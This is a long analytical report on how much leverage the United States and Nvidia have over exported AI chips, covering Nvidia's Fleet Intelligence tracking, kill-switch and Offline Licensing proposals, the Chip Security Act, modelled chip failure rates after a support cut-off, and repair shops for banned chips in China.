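Nvidia alone designs the AI chips, Grace processors, switch chips and the boards that carry them. Its partners make most of the remaining parts. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the trays, and specialist suppliers make the bundle of more than 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack. Others make the cold plates, metal blocks that carry heat from the chips into the cooling liquid. In 2024 Nvidia gave the mechanical and cooling designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, so other manufacturers can learn to make many of these parts. Several companies already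 sell pumps and power equipment. An owner cut off from Nvidia would probably have more trouble replacing the boards than the liquid cooling.

### What Nvidia can observe

Nvidia's main tool for monitoring chips after delivery is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as an optional service for data-center operators. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The operator installs a small program on each server and enrolls it with Nvidia's service. The program then reports how busy the chips are, along with their power use, temperature and errors.

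The program can read this information but can't change the server's settings. Nvidia publishes the program's source code, so operators can check what it sends. On machines without a network connection, an offline mode saves the data to files.

Another function, attestation, checks that a chip is genuine and that no one has tampered with its firmware. The chip measures its own configuration and signs the result, and Nvidia's server compares it with the expected values. This happens daily or on request, but only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100 but does not offer attestation for it. An operator that lost access to Nvidia's server would also lose this check, whose results it may have been showing to security-conscious customers.

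Nvidia told Wccftech that the technology helps indicate the country in which a chip is operating. One method measures how long a message takes to travel between the chip and a server at a known location:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within one millisecond is no more than about 100 kilometers from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because congestion and indirect cable routes also cause delays.

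Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such location verification methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but perhaps not a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. The article also warns that attackers with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

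Fleet Intelligence raises the chance of being caught much more for companies that move chips than for those that rent them to barred customers, because location checks miss unlawful rentals.

Nvidia has gradually made the optional service a requirement for some computing providers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud providers (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, which already covered over 100,000 chips.

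The announcement did not include a start date, a list of affected chips, or the consequences for a provider that refused. According to Voltgrid News, the tool has become a condition of buying, which would mean that a provider that refused would be cut off from supply.

Some providers have another reason to cooperate because they sell computing power back to Nvidia. Nvidia sets detailed requirements for these providers and revised them twice between February and June (NVIDIA, 2026). Losing Nvidia as a customer could hurt them even if their chips needed no more repairs.

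Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence depends on the operator to keep it running. A server that stops reporting might have broken down, lost its connection, been taken out of service or been moved off-site, and someone may have to visit to find out which. Nvidia says it will keep checking at customer sites that its products are where they should be. In its announcement, Nvidia presents the tool as a way for customers to prepare for BIS audits and doesn't commit to sending BIS data continuously.

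### The dispute over kill switches

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could learn through Fleet Intelligence that someone had smuggled chips to China and still be unable to disable them. The closest thing to an off switch in Nvidia's current products is the virtualization subscription, which affects only customers who use that software.

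In 2025, after the United States lifted restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with export controls, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that the regulator wanted to know whether the chips had a backdoor, a hidden means of access for outsiders. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents on the alleged backdoor.

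Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". In the Nvidia post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argues that hackers could use any built-in means of disabling chips against hospitals or air-traffic systems. The post recalls the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it because of the government's access.

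The post distinguishes hardware controls that the user can't remove from optional software, such as the feature that lets people erase a lost phone. Firmware falls between the two, because the owner decides whether to install an update but can't read all of its code or replace it with another company's version. Even if everything Nvidia says about its present chips is true, it could still write future firmware that stops working under certain conditions.

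Firmware with a hidden off switch would affect only owners who installed it, presumably those who trusted Nvidia or badly needed the update. An owner that suspected a switch could keep its old version. Threats to disable chips thus weaken the threat to withdraw support, because they give owners a reason to stop relying on that support. The H20 dispute shows that Nvidia can face such suspicion even while denying that any switch exists, and a law requiring one would make the suspicion harder to dispel.

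### Offline Licensing

Offline Licensing would make chips stop working unless their owners regularly obtained new permission to use them. Petrie's 2024 report describes a version for chips already on the market, building on proposals by Aarne and colleagues and Kulp and colleagues. The permission is a small digital file, here called a permit to distinguish it from an export license. The regulator signs each permit, which allows one specific chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles (the basic steps of a processor).

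When the chip starts, it checks that the permit is genuine, is meant for that chip and hasn't been used before. It then records the permit as used and begins counting cycles. When it has used all the cycles the permit allows, it stops and checks for another permit, and it does not compute without one. The owner can request permits by email and load them as files, so the chip never needs an internet connection.

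Petrie's example permit allows 10¹⁵ cycles. Its duration is

*T* = *N* / *f*

where *N* is the number of cycles and *f* is how many the chip performs each second. At 1.7 billion a second, the permit lasts about 590,000 seconds, or just under seven days. The 10,000-chip company would need 10,000 new permits a week, which software could handle automatically.

The regulator may have to issue longer-lasting permits because the chip has little memory for recording them. Petrie suggests recording used permits in memory that can't return to an earlier state, but thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits there. If each permit used up one bit and the chip had 100 to spare, permits would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of continuous use. With 20 bits, they would have to last about three months, and a company that lost its permission could keep running the chip for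 up to three months.

Even so, the threat would be far stronger than a threat to cut off support, which gave $40 million of leverage in the hypothetical case of the barred customer. If losing the use of the entire cluster cost that customer $800 million, the same odds would give $160 million of leverage, well above the $60 million profit from breaking the conditions. The customer would then have reason to comply even if it never wanted to buy another chip.

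Petrie acknowledges several limits of the design. Without hardware changes, it is vulnerable to physical attacks on the chips, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of them. The regulator's private key must stay secret, and each firmware release needs thorough testing because one flawed version could undermine the system. Public documents imply that the H100 has the most important security features, but don't show how much suitable memory it has left. Losing power would also erase the unused part of a permit, penalizing an honest operator with an unreliable electricity supply.

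The greatest obstacle for chips already installed is that the owner must accept the new firmware. Petrie suggests that governments could compel the update or make it a condition of favorable treatment on future export licenses. Nvidia could also make the update a condition of keeping the warranty valid. If the buyer is beyond the reach of American courts, the off switch would at first depend on the buyer wanting more chips or repairs. New chips avoid this problem because the factory can install the firmware before shipment.

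Petrie estimates that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, with deployment possible within a year. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, Ansari (2026) rates a related technology, on-chip metering, as still needing research. Metering counts the calculations a chip performs. The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Petrie's design counts only clock cycles, which is simpler and may explain part of the difference.

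More secure designs would build the control into the chip. Ansari describes a later proposal by Petrie to scatter as many as 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each checking permits separately. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a percent. Another design puts a single protected processor between the AI chip and the outside world. That processor would be easier to shield, but its failure would stop the whole chip, and no one has published how much the design would slow the chip down.

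Nvidia's objections to kill switches apply to most of these designs. An attacker who gained control of the permit system might disable many data centers at once, and a foreign government may not accept the United States having that power even if the system is perfectly secure. Petrie responds, in part, that chips with such controls might be approved for customers who otherwise couldn't buy them. That prospect would matter less to a buyer that can turn to a Chinese supplier than to one with no better option.

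### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main bill in Congress on tracking exported chips, would not require Offline Licensing. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to an indictment the week before, in which prosecutors accused a Supermicro co-founder of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

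The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips. The text Rehman quotes applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip that stays with the same owner for the same use would apparently be exempt. Periodic on-site audits would count as a mechanism, so Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require random or short-notice inspections, which are standard for nuclear sites.

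In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, the bill's co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for chips whose operators cooperate.

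Supporters have tried to attach the measure to the annual defense act, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment under which the Commerce Department would first assess ways to verify whether someone had illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip. The word "accessed" could extend the assessment to unlawful remote use. By July, sources expected the Senate's version of the defense act to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

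The final text of the defense act was due in December. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not enacted the Chip Security Act by December 5. If Congress enacted it that month on the committee's terms, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

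## How fast an unsupported cluster would lose capacity

How fast a cluster loses capacity without vendor support depends mainly on the annual failure rate, the share of working AI chips that fail permanently in a year. Operators have published plenty of data on failures, but they mostly count interruptions to their work, few of which permanently disable a chip. Counting every interruption as a permanent failure makes a support cut-off look several times as damaging as it probably is.

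### Interruptions and dead chips

When thousands of chips train one AI model, each does part of the calculation and keeps exchanging results with the others. If one stops, the rest have to wait, and the operator restarts the job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Operators therefore count interruptions carefully, whatever the cause.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned, during 54 days of training on Nvidia H100 chips. Meta used 16,384 of the chips, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. It attributed 148 of the 419 unplanned interruptions to faulty AI chips and 72 to HBM3, the fast memory packaged with each chip. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

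A simple formula turns such counts into an annual failure rate:

*f* = (*n* / *N*) × (365 / *d*)

Here *n* is the number of failures, *N* the number of chips and *d* the number of days. The 148 interruptions from faulty chips give 6 percent a year, and adding the 72 from memory gives 9 percent. (The share that Meta printed for faulty chips, 30.1 percent, would match 126 interruptions and a rate of 5 percent, but the counts only add up to 419 with 148.)

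Both rates assume that each interruption permanently disabled a different chip, and Meta didn't report how many chips it replaced. Its staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, but that doesn't show how many chips failed, because automated systems can remove a server with a failed chip from a job as easily as they can restart one whose chips all still work.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that an operator can fix by restarting on the same hardware from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. In the two measurements it cites, restarts fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and 73 percent in a study of 256 chips. Some of the remaining failures needed only a reset, which an owner can do without the vendor.

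A memory fault can end a job without permanently disabling the chip. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces a ByteDance classification in which ECC errors, where memory returns corrupted data, accounted for 38.9 percent of failures. When an H100 finds an error it can't correct, it tries to stop only the affected program. At the next reset, it replaces the faulty row of memory with one of up to 512 spares built into the chip, which can then run jobs again.

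### Chips that operators actually replaced

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports errors and replacements on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 448 A100 chips logged 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, and the operators replaced four chips. Its 608 H100s logged 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, and the operators replaced two. The replacements work out to 0.4 percent of the A100s and 0.8 percent of the H100s a year.

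These counts directly measure what matters for a support cut-off, but they are very small. Two replacements in that much use are consistent with a true rate of about 0.1 to 3 percent. Delta's A100s were also busy only 51 percent of the time, and its H100s only 41 percent. Assuming wear rises in proportion to use, constant work would raise the rates to about 0.7 and 2 percent.

The replaced A100s would no longer start, while the replaced H100s had memory faults that they could no longer work around. Cui and colleagues recorded eight cases in which an H100 failed to replace a faulty memory row with a spare, and none on the A100s over a much longer period. Delta's H100s have 2.4 times as much memory as its A100s but no more spare rows, so they may run out of spares sooner as they age. However, 146 days of H100 data is too little to tell.

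Weak chips also tend to fail early. In an earlier version of the study, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found that most of the uncorrectable memory errors on 848 older chips occurred during testing and affected fewer than one chip in a hundred. The operators probably replaced those chips. A buyer that loses support in its first weeks may be stuck with its defective chips, while one that loses it a year later will already have replaced most of them.

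Meta's more recent data suggest that the Llama 3 interruption rate was itself high. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 interruptions on about 32,000 chips, or 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day. The Llama 3 run had 3.8, assuming eight chips to a server. Faulty chips caused only 7.4 percent of the newer interruptions. Even if every one of those faults meant a dead chip, the cluster would lose 0.8 percent of its chips a year, or about 3 percent if memory faults are included.

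In the same data, Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, so one bad machine can inflate the count. But Meta also credits part of the drop in chip faults to aggressively isolating faulty chips, which prevents further interruptions but also takes those chips out of use. An owner that couldn't get replacements would probably keep such chips running longer and put up with more interruptions.

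Some evidence points to higher rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) says IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If those figures are the share of eight-chip servers that failed, and every failure was one dead AI chip, then 3 to 7.5 percent of the chips would fail each year. But servers also fail because of drives, ordinary memory and power supplies. IBM's need for vendor repair may partly reflect its support contracts, since a customer that has already paid for repairs has little reason to do its own.

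Meta also studied two research clusters of A100 chips and advised finding and repairing vulnerable machines early. But the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again even after repair, so its team excluded them from large training jobs. Excluding these machines and addressing recurring faults cut the cluster's daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

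The best-supported estimate is that about 1 percent of A100 and H100 chips fail permanently each year, and 3 percent is a reasonable cautious estimate. The 6 and 9 percent rates are useful as pessimistic cases, but they depend on an assumption that Delta's record makes very doubtful.

### Older machines and newer ones

Delta's record covers less than three years. The American supercomputer Titan ran for nearly seven, with 18,688 Nvidia chips. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues) analyzes more than 100,000 chip-years of its operation. Titan needed three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of its chips and one on their circuit boards. The abstract of *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, 2023) mentions records for more than 30,000 chips. That implies over 11,000 replacements,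 though the rework probably accounts for many of them.

Titan's chips were several generations older than the H100, so its failure rate is a poor guide to that of a modern cluster. Its rework is more relevant because it shows that a defect in a batch of boards can affect thousands of chips at once. An owner without vendor support would have no one to replace those boards. An estimate based on ordinary years leaves out this risk.

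The Titan team also found that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat from its chips. An unsupported owner may therefore be able to lose chips more slowly by cooling them better, which would use more electricity, or by running them below full power, which would make them slower.

For Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the evidence concerns early reliability problems rather than replacements. Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) that no one had yet completed a large training run on 72-chip GB200 racks. The copper links at the back of the rack remained unreliable even after long testing, and operators complained about the tools for diagnosing them. Patel and Nishball expected considerable improvement by the end of that year, but it would have to come from Nvidia and its partners. A buyer cut off during such a period would be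 left with the early problems unfixed.

A fault in one of these racks can also affect several connected trays at once, according to Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*. The failure rate of single chips therefore understates the disruption a rack's owner may face.

### A model of the decay

Suppose that every working chip has the same chance of failing permanently at any moment, regardless of its age or what happens to the others. The share still working after *t* years is then

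*S*(*t*) = exp(−*ft*)

where *f* is the annual failure rate and exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The losses shrink slightly each year because fewer chips remain to fail. At 6 percent, 94 percent of the chips survive one year, 84 percent survive three and 74 percent survive five.

The share of servers with every chip working falls much faster than the share of working chips. If a server has *k* chips and each fails at an annual rate *f*, the chance that none has failed after *t* years is exp(−*kft*). With eight chips per server and a 6 percent failure rate, 62 percent of servers are still complete after one year and 24 percent after three. At a 1 percent failure rate, the shares are 92 percent and 79 percent.

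The owner can avoid most of this loss by cannibalizing incomplete servers. In the 10,000-chip example, a failure rate of 6 percent leaves about 775 of the 1,250 servers complete after one year. Technicians can raise that to about 1,175 by moving working chips out of some incomplete servers to fill others. Incomplete servers can also still do some work. *FailSafe* (2025) describes running AI models on seven chips instead of eight, although this makes it harder to divide the work evenly.

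Cannibalization matters even more for 72-chip racks. If the company had bought 139 of these racks, after one year at 6 percent about 79 percent of its four-chip trays would be complete, but only one or two racks would be. The company would have to swap trays between racks or run racks with chips missing. At 1 percent, about half of the racks would still be complete.

Spare chips delay the decline, and repairs slow it down. If the owner has *s* spares and can repair a share *r* of the chips that fail, its *N* installed chips stay at full strength for

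*t*₀ = *s* / ((1 − *r*) × *f* × *N*)

years, after which the number declines at the reduced rate (1 − *r*) × *f*. With the 200 spares from the earlier licensing example and no repairs, the stock lasts two years at 1 percent, four months at 6 percent and less than three months at 9 percent.

The table shows how many of the 10,000 chips would still be working.

| Annual failure rate | Spares and repairs | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
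|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 9,900 | 9,700 | 9,510 |
| 1% | 200 spares | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,700 |
| 1% | 200 spares, half of failures repaired | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,950 |
| 6% | None | 9,420 | 8,350 | 7,410 |
| 6% | 200 spares | 9,610 | 8,520 | 7,560 |
| 6% | 200 spares, half of failures repaired | 9,900 | 9,320 | 8,780 |
| 9% | None | 9,140 | 7,630 | 6,380 |
| 9% | 200 spares | 9,320 | 7,790 | 6,510 |
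| 9% | 200 spares, half of failures repaired | 9,750 | 8,910 | 8,150 |

Only the counts behind the failure rates come from measurements. The 200 spares and the repair of half the failures are assumptions, though workshops in China already repair some Nvidia chips. The model also assumes that repaired chips are no more likely to fail than others, which contradicts the BlueLM engineers' experience. It uses a constant failure rate, so it leaves out early defects and aging, and it treats failures as independent, so it misses defects that affect whole batches, as happened with Titan.

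Real operators often hold more spares than the example allows. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 eight-chip servers, with four more in reserve because hardware problems came up almost every week. The same proportion would give the 10,000-chip company about 670 spare chips, enough for more than six years at 1 percent a year or 13 months at 6 percent. If its license doesn't allow that many extra chips, the company can set aside some of its 10,000 as spares, but it gives up their output from the start.

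These failure rates suggest that chip failures alone give the United States little leverage. In the earlier hypothetical case, losing the whole cluster cost the company $800 million, and breaking its license conditions raised the chance of a cut-off by 20 percentage points. Suppose the company can move chips between servers, has no spares, and would have earned the $800 million evenly over five years. Chip failures after a cut-off would then cost it about $20 million at an annual failure rate of 1 percent, $109 million at 6 percent and $156 million at 9 percent. Multiplying these losses by the 20-point increase in risk gives leverage of $4 million, $22 million or $31 million, compared with the $60 million profit from the barred customer. A support cut-off would be a serious deterrent only if the company lost much more than the failed chips.

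### Fixes that never arrive

Some of those other losses come from software. Operators treat some security flaws as urgent, even though an unpatched flaw doesn't wear out a chip and does no harm until an attacker exploits it. According to Cui and colleagues, Delta's staff may restart the entire system to install a security update for the chip driver.

The danger from unfixed software flaws rises suddenly each time one is found, so an annual percentage of lost capacity describes it poorly. If, for illustration, researchers find an average of one serious flaw a year in code that only Nvidia can fix, the chance that they have found at least one after *t* years is 1 − exp(−*t*), or 8 percent after a month, 63 percent after a year and 95 percent after three.

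The risk from an unpatched security flaw depends on who uses the cluster. A company that trains its own models can keep outsiders off the machines and accept the remaining risk. A cloud company whose customers share servers is more exposed, because one customer might use the flaw to reach another's data. The company could give each customer whole servers or write its own fixes for the open-source part of the driver. Customers such as banks might still leave if it could no longer promise them up-to-date software. Customers with no legal way to get the chips would probably be less demanding.

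Updates also fix faults that look like failing hardware. A small processor inside each A100, which takes over some of the driver's work, caused 3,857 of the critical errors on Delta. Its counterpart in the H100s caused three. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to better drivers. Bugs in the processor's firmware can cause such errors, and owners can't correct signed firmware themselves, though they can sometimes work around the bugs. The cloud company AWS recommends switching the processor off, which makes the chips more stable but slower.

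Such bugs can also come from companies other than Nvidia. In Meta's run on 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues blame a growing number of solid-state drive failures on a fatal firmware bug that stopped the drives from accepting new data. An unsupported owner could buy drives from another maker, but couldn't do the same for an AI chip with a similar firmware bug.

The largest measured benefit of updates is speed. Patel and Nishball trained a test model on the same 128 H100s using successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, updates alone raised throughput by 57 percent for 16-bit calculations and 34 percent for 8-bit ones. Nvidia's engineers had rewritten routines for arithmetic and for passing data between chips.

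An owner who lost updates in January would have kept the January speed. By December, its chips would have been doing about 36 percent less work on the 16-bit test than identical chips with current software. Five years of chip failures at 9 percent a year would cause about the same loss. However, the 36 percent figure comes from a single test model, and a strong engineering team could have made some of the improvements itself.

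The benefit also shrinks as a chip ages. On a smaller model, Patel and Nishball found only slight gains between November 2024 and April 2025, nearly two years after large-scale use of the H100 began. The owner therefore loses the most speed from a cut-off during roughly the first two years of a chip's life.

An old driver's limits on new programs tend to matter only after several years. Even then, owners can often keep using older versions of open-source tools or adapt new programs to them. These workarounds become expensive if AI developers adopt a new type of model that needs functions missing from the old driver.

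Researchers outside Nvidia also publish ways to get more work out of unreliable hardware. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into groups of chips so that the other groups can continue when one fails. On about 98,000 chips, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. When a failure leaves the hardware usable, a method by Kim and colleagues recovers 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best existing methods. They plan to release their code. Nvidia cannot withhold methods like these, but the owner needs skilled programmers to use them.

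### Cables, switches and cooling

A cluster's network has far more parts than the cluster has chips, and published estimates can suggest that those parts fail often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that each link between a server and a switch lasts five years on average. With 100,000 such links, the first failure would come in under half an hour. At that rate, the 10,000-chip company, with one link per chip, would have about 2,000 link failures a year.

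The five-year life is an illustration, and measured failure rates are much lower than it implies. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports figures from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, where each month 0.057 percent of these links fail and 0.051 percent of the switches crash or have critical errors. For 10,000 links and 216 switches, that means about 68 link failures and one or two switch failures a year. Meta's run on 32,000 chips gives a similar result when scaled to 10,000 chips and a full year, with about 56 interruptions from switches and cables and three from cooling.

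The company can buy most cables on the open market and stockpile them. Nvidia's switches are harder to replace, but the company could take one from a part of the cluster it has stripped for spares. It could also connect each server to two switches, as Alibaba does, so that a single failure doesn't cut the server off.

In a liquid-cooled cluster, a broken pump can stop a whole rack. The owner can usually replace the pump without Nvidia's help, but the rack sits idle until the part arrives. If the owner has prepared, network and cooling faults seem more likely to add steady maintenance costs than to make the cluster fail.

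### Rivals with newer chips

While the company keeps its old chips running, its competitors are buying better ones. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that its GB300 racks process up to 50 times as much per megawatt as the H100's generation. For AI services that must respond quickly, Nvidia says each unit of text costs up to 35 times less. Vendors choose flattering comparisons, and the gap is probably smaller for many other uses. But Nvidia had already presented the next generation, Rubin, in detail in January 2026 (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*).

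The owner falls behind because it can't buy new chips, so this loss comes from the supply cut-off rather than the end of servicing. Newer chips also tend to lower the price of computing, so each old chip is worth less and its failure costs the owner less. Technical progress therefore strengthens the threat to withhold future chips and weakens the threat to stop repairing old ones.

Old chips can still be worth running for a long time. Patel and Nishball put the full cost of an H100, including its purchase, at $1.42 an hour. The earlier estimate of $20 million a year to run 10,000 chips is about 23 cents an hour per chip. If prices fell 80 percent from $1.42, to about 28 cents, the owner would lose money on the original investment but still cover the running cost. In the uses where Nvidia's 35-fold claim holds, however, prices could fall below the running cost.

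### Timetable

The table applies to the 10,000-chip company after it loses support. The first two rows assume no spares or repairs and cover annual failure rates from 1 to 9 percent, though the low end is more likely. The third row scales up the figures from Alibaba and Meta, the fourth uses the assumed rate of one serious flaw a year, and the fifth is based on the H100 tests. The last two rows are rough judgments.

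| Effect | After one month | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips lost | 8–75 | 100–860 | 300–2,370 |
| Servers still complete without cannibalization | 94–99% | 49–92% | 12–79% |
| Network faults so far | About 5 | 55–70 | 165–205 |
| Chance of a serious flaw that only Nvidia can fix | 8% | 63% | 95% |
| Speed compared with the same chips on current software | Almost the same | Up to 36% lower for a recent chip, little different for an older one | Gap probably growing slowly, if at all |
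| New AI programs | Nearly all run | Most run, some after changes | More need a newer driver or substantial rewriting |
| Position against rivals, if the company also loses supply | Little change | Rivals are installing a newer generation | Rivals may be two generations ahead |

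## Computing equipment that lost its vendor's support

How quickly a cluster declines after the vendor stops supporting it depends partly on what its owner does. The table covers four cases in which owners lost a vendor's help or worked under the threat of losing it. In most of them, how much capacity users kept is the hardest thing to establish.

| Case | What the users lost | What they did | Capacity they kept | Evidence |
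|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned Nvidia chips in China, since 2022 | Official repairs, parts and warranties | Paid local repair shops | Unknown, but buyers still pay very high prices | Interviews with repairers and traders |
| Nvidia's exit from Russia, since 2022 | New chips and software licenses | Served fewer customers per machine, bought through middlemen | A quarter in one cloud-gaming example, otherwise unknown | Mostly secondhand press reports |
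| Chip-making machines in China, since 2018 | American engineers, and possibly Dutch ones | Relied on their own staff and other suppliers | Very little at one company, most at another | Press reports and products on sale |
| India's Cray supercomputer, from 1989 | A second machine, but not support for the first | Accepted the conditions and built their own computers | All of it | Regulations and press reports |

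### Repair shops in Shenzhen

The United States barred sales of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, so Nvidia can't legally repair or replace those chips there. Local firms repair them instead. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report from July 2025, cites two such firms in Shenzhen for an estimate of around a dozen. They mostly fix H100s. Some of the A100s they see may have reached China lawfully, because Nvidia had sold that chip for over two years before the ban.

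One of the two firms had spent 15 years repairing Nvidia's gaming chips before it took on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. It advertised a room with space for 256 servers for testing repaired chips in conditions like those of a customer's data center. The other firm had switched that year from renting out chips to repairing them. It said it could handle up to 200 a month, and charged about a tenth of a chip's original price. The work ranged from mending fans to diagnosing memory faults and replacing broken parts.

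GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) documents visits to shops in Hong Kong and mainland China that salvaged spare parts from the failed boards of banned chips. One man routinely took chips off their boards and gave them new solder contacts. Some shops built cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. Adding memory is easiest when it sits in separate chips on the board, as it does on gaming cards. An H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, so if the memory fails, a repairer probably needs another working H100.

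Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". But some firms repair hundreds of chips a month for paying customers, mainly H100s and A100s, which casts doubt on the technical claim. The claim may be truer of the newest machines, because a shop that can repair one board may be unable to trace a fault through a 72-chip rack.

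The economic part is inconsistent with the firms' repair prices. At annual failure rates of 1 to 9 percent, the 10,000-chip company would have 100 to 900 dead chips a year. Repairing them all at $2,800 each would cost between $0.3 million and $2.5 million, compared with about $20 million a year to run the data center. Even 900 repairs would take the larger firm less than two months. Some dead chips will be beyond repair, but the owner can strip those for parts.

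Industry sources were much more pessimistic, telling Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, 20 to 50 percent would need a repair each year. Many of those repairs may be for fans and other faults that don't count as permanent failures, and some of the chips had been running around the clock for years. Repairs would still be worth paying for even if the company needed 5,000 a year. At $2,800 each, they would cost $14 million, while owning and running 10,000 H100s costs about $124 million a year at Patel and Nishball's estimate of $1.42 an hour per chip.

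Nobody knows how many banned chips are in China, so the number of repairs can't be used to determine which failure rate is right. Together the two firms could fix up to 8,400 chips a year. That many repairs would imply roughly 90,000 to 840,000 chips in use if 1 to 9 percent fail each year, but only 17,000 to 42,000 if 20 to 50 percent need repair.

Reporting from 2026 has dealt more with the sale of banned chips than with their repair. Shalev (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*, relays a Washington Post report from November that traders were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, which sold for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, gives the markup as $2.8 million, apparently also for one server. Buyers who pay five to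 seven times the American price for a machine that Nvidia won't service must expect to get a lot of use out of it.

The prices don't measure how much more the same buyers would pay for a supported server, but they do change with supply. The asking price had been $2 million two months earlier, and it rose as new licensing rules for Southeast Asia disrupted the smugglers' main route. Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, links that disruption to a shortage of AI chips in China.

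All the accounts of this case come from repairers, who want customers, and Nvidia, which wants buyers to believe that only its own support is adequate. Neither has published the share of chips still working in any unsupported data center. The reports show that owners in China can buy repairs, but not how much capacity those repairs preserve.

### Owners who counted on support

A buyer of smuggled chips knows from the start that Nvidia won't help. It can choose servers that local shops know how to fix, buy extra ones for parts, and hire people who can maintain them without Nvidia's support. A licensed company has less reason to do any of this. It may have a warranty, a service contract and a stock of spares limited by its license, and it may find out only after support is cut off that nobody on its staff can repair a board.

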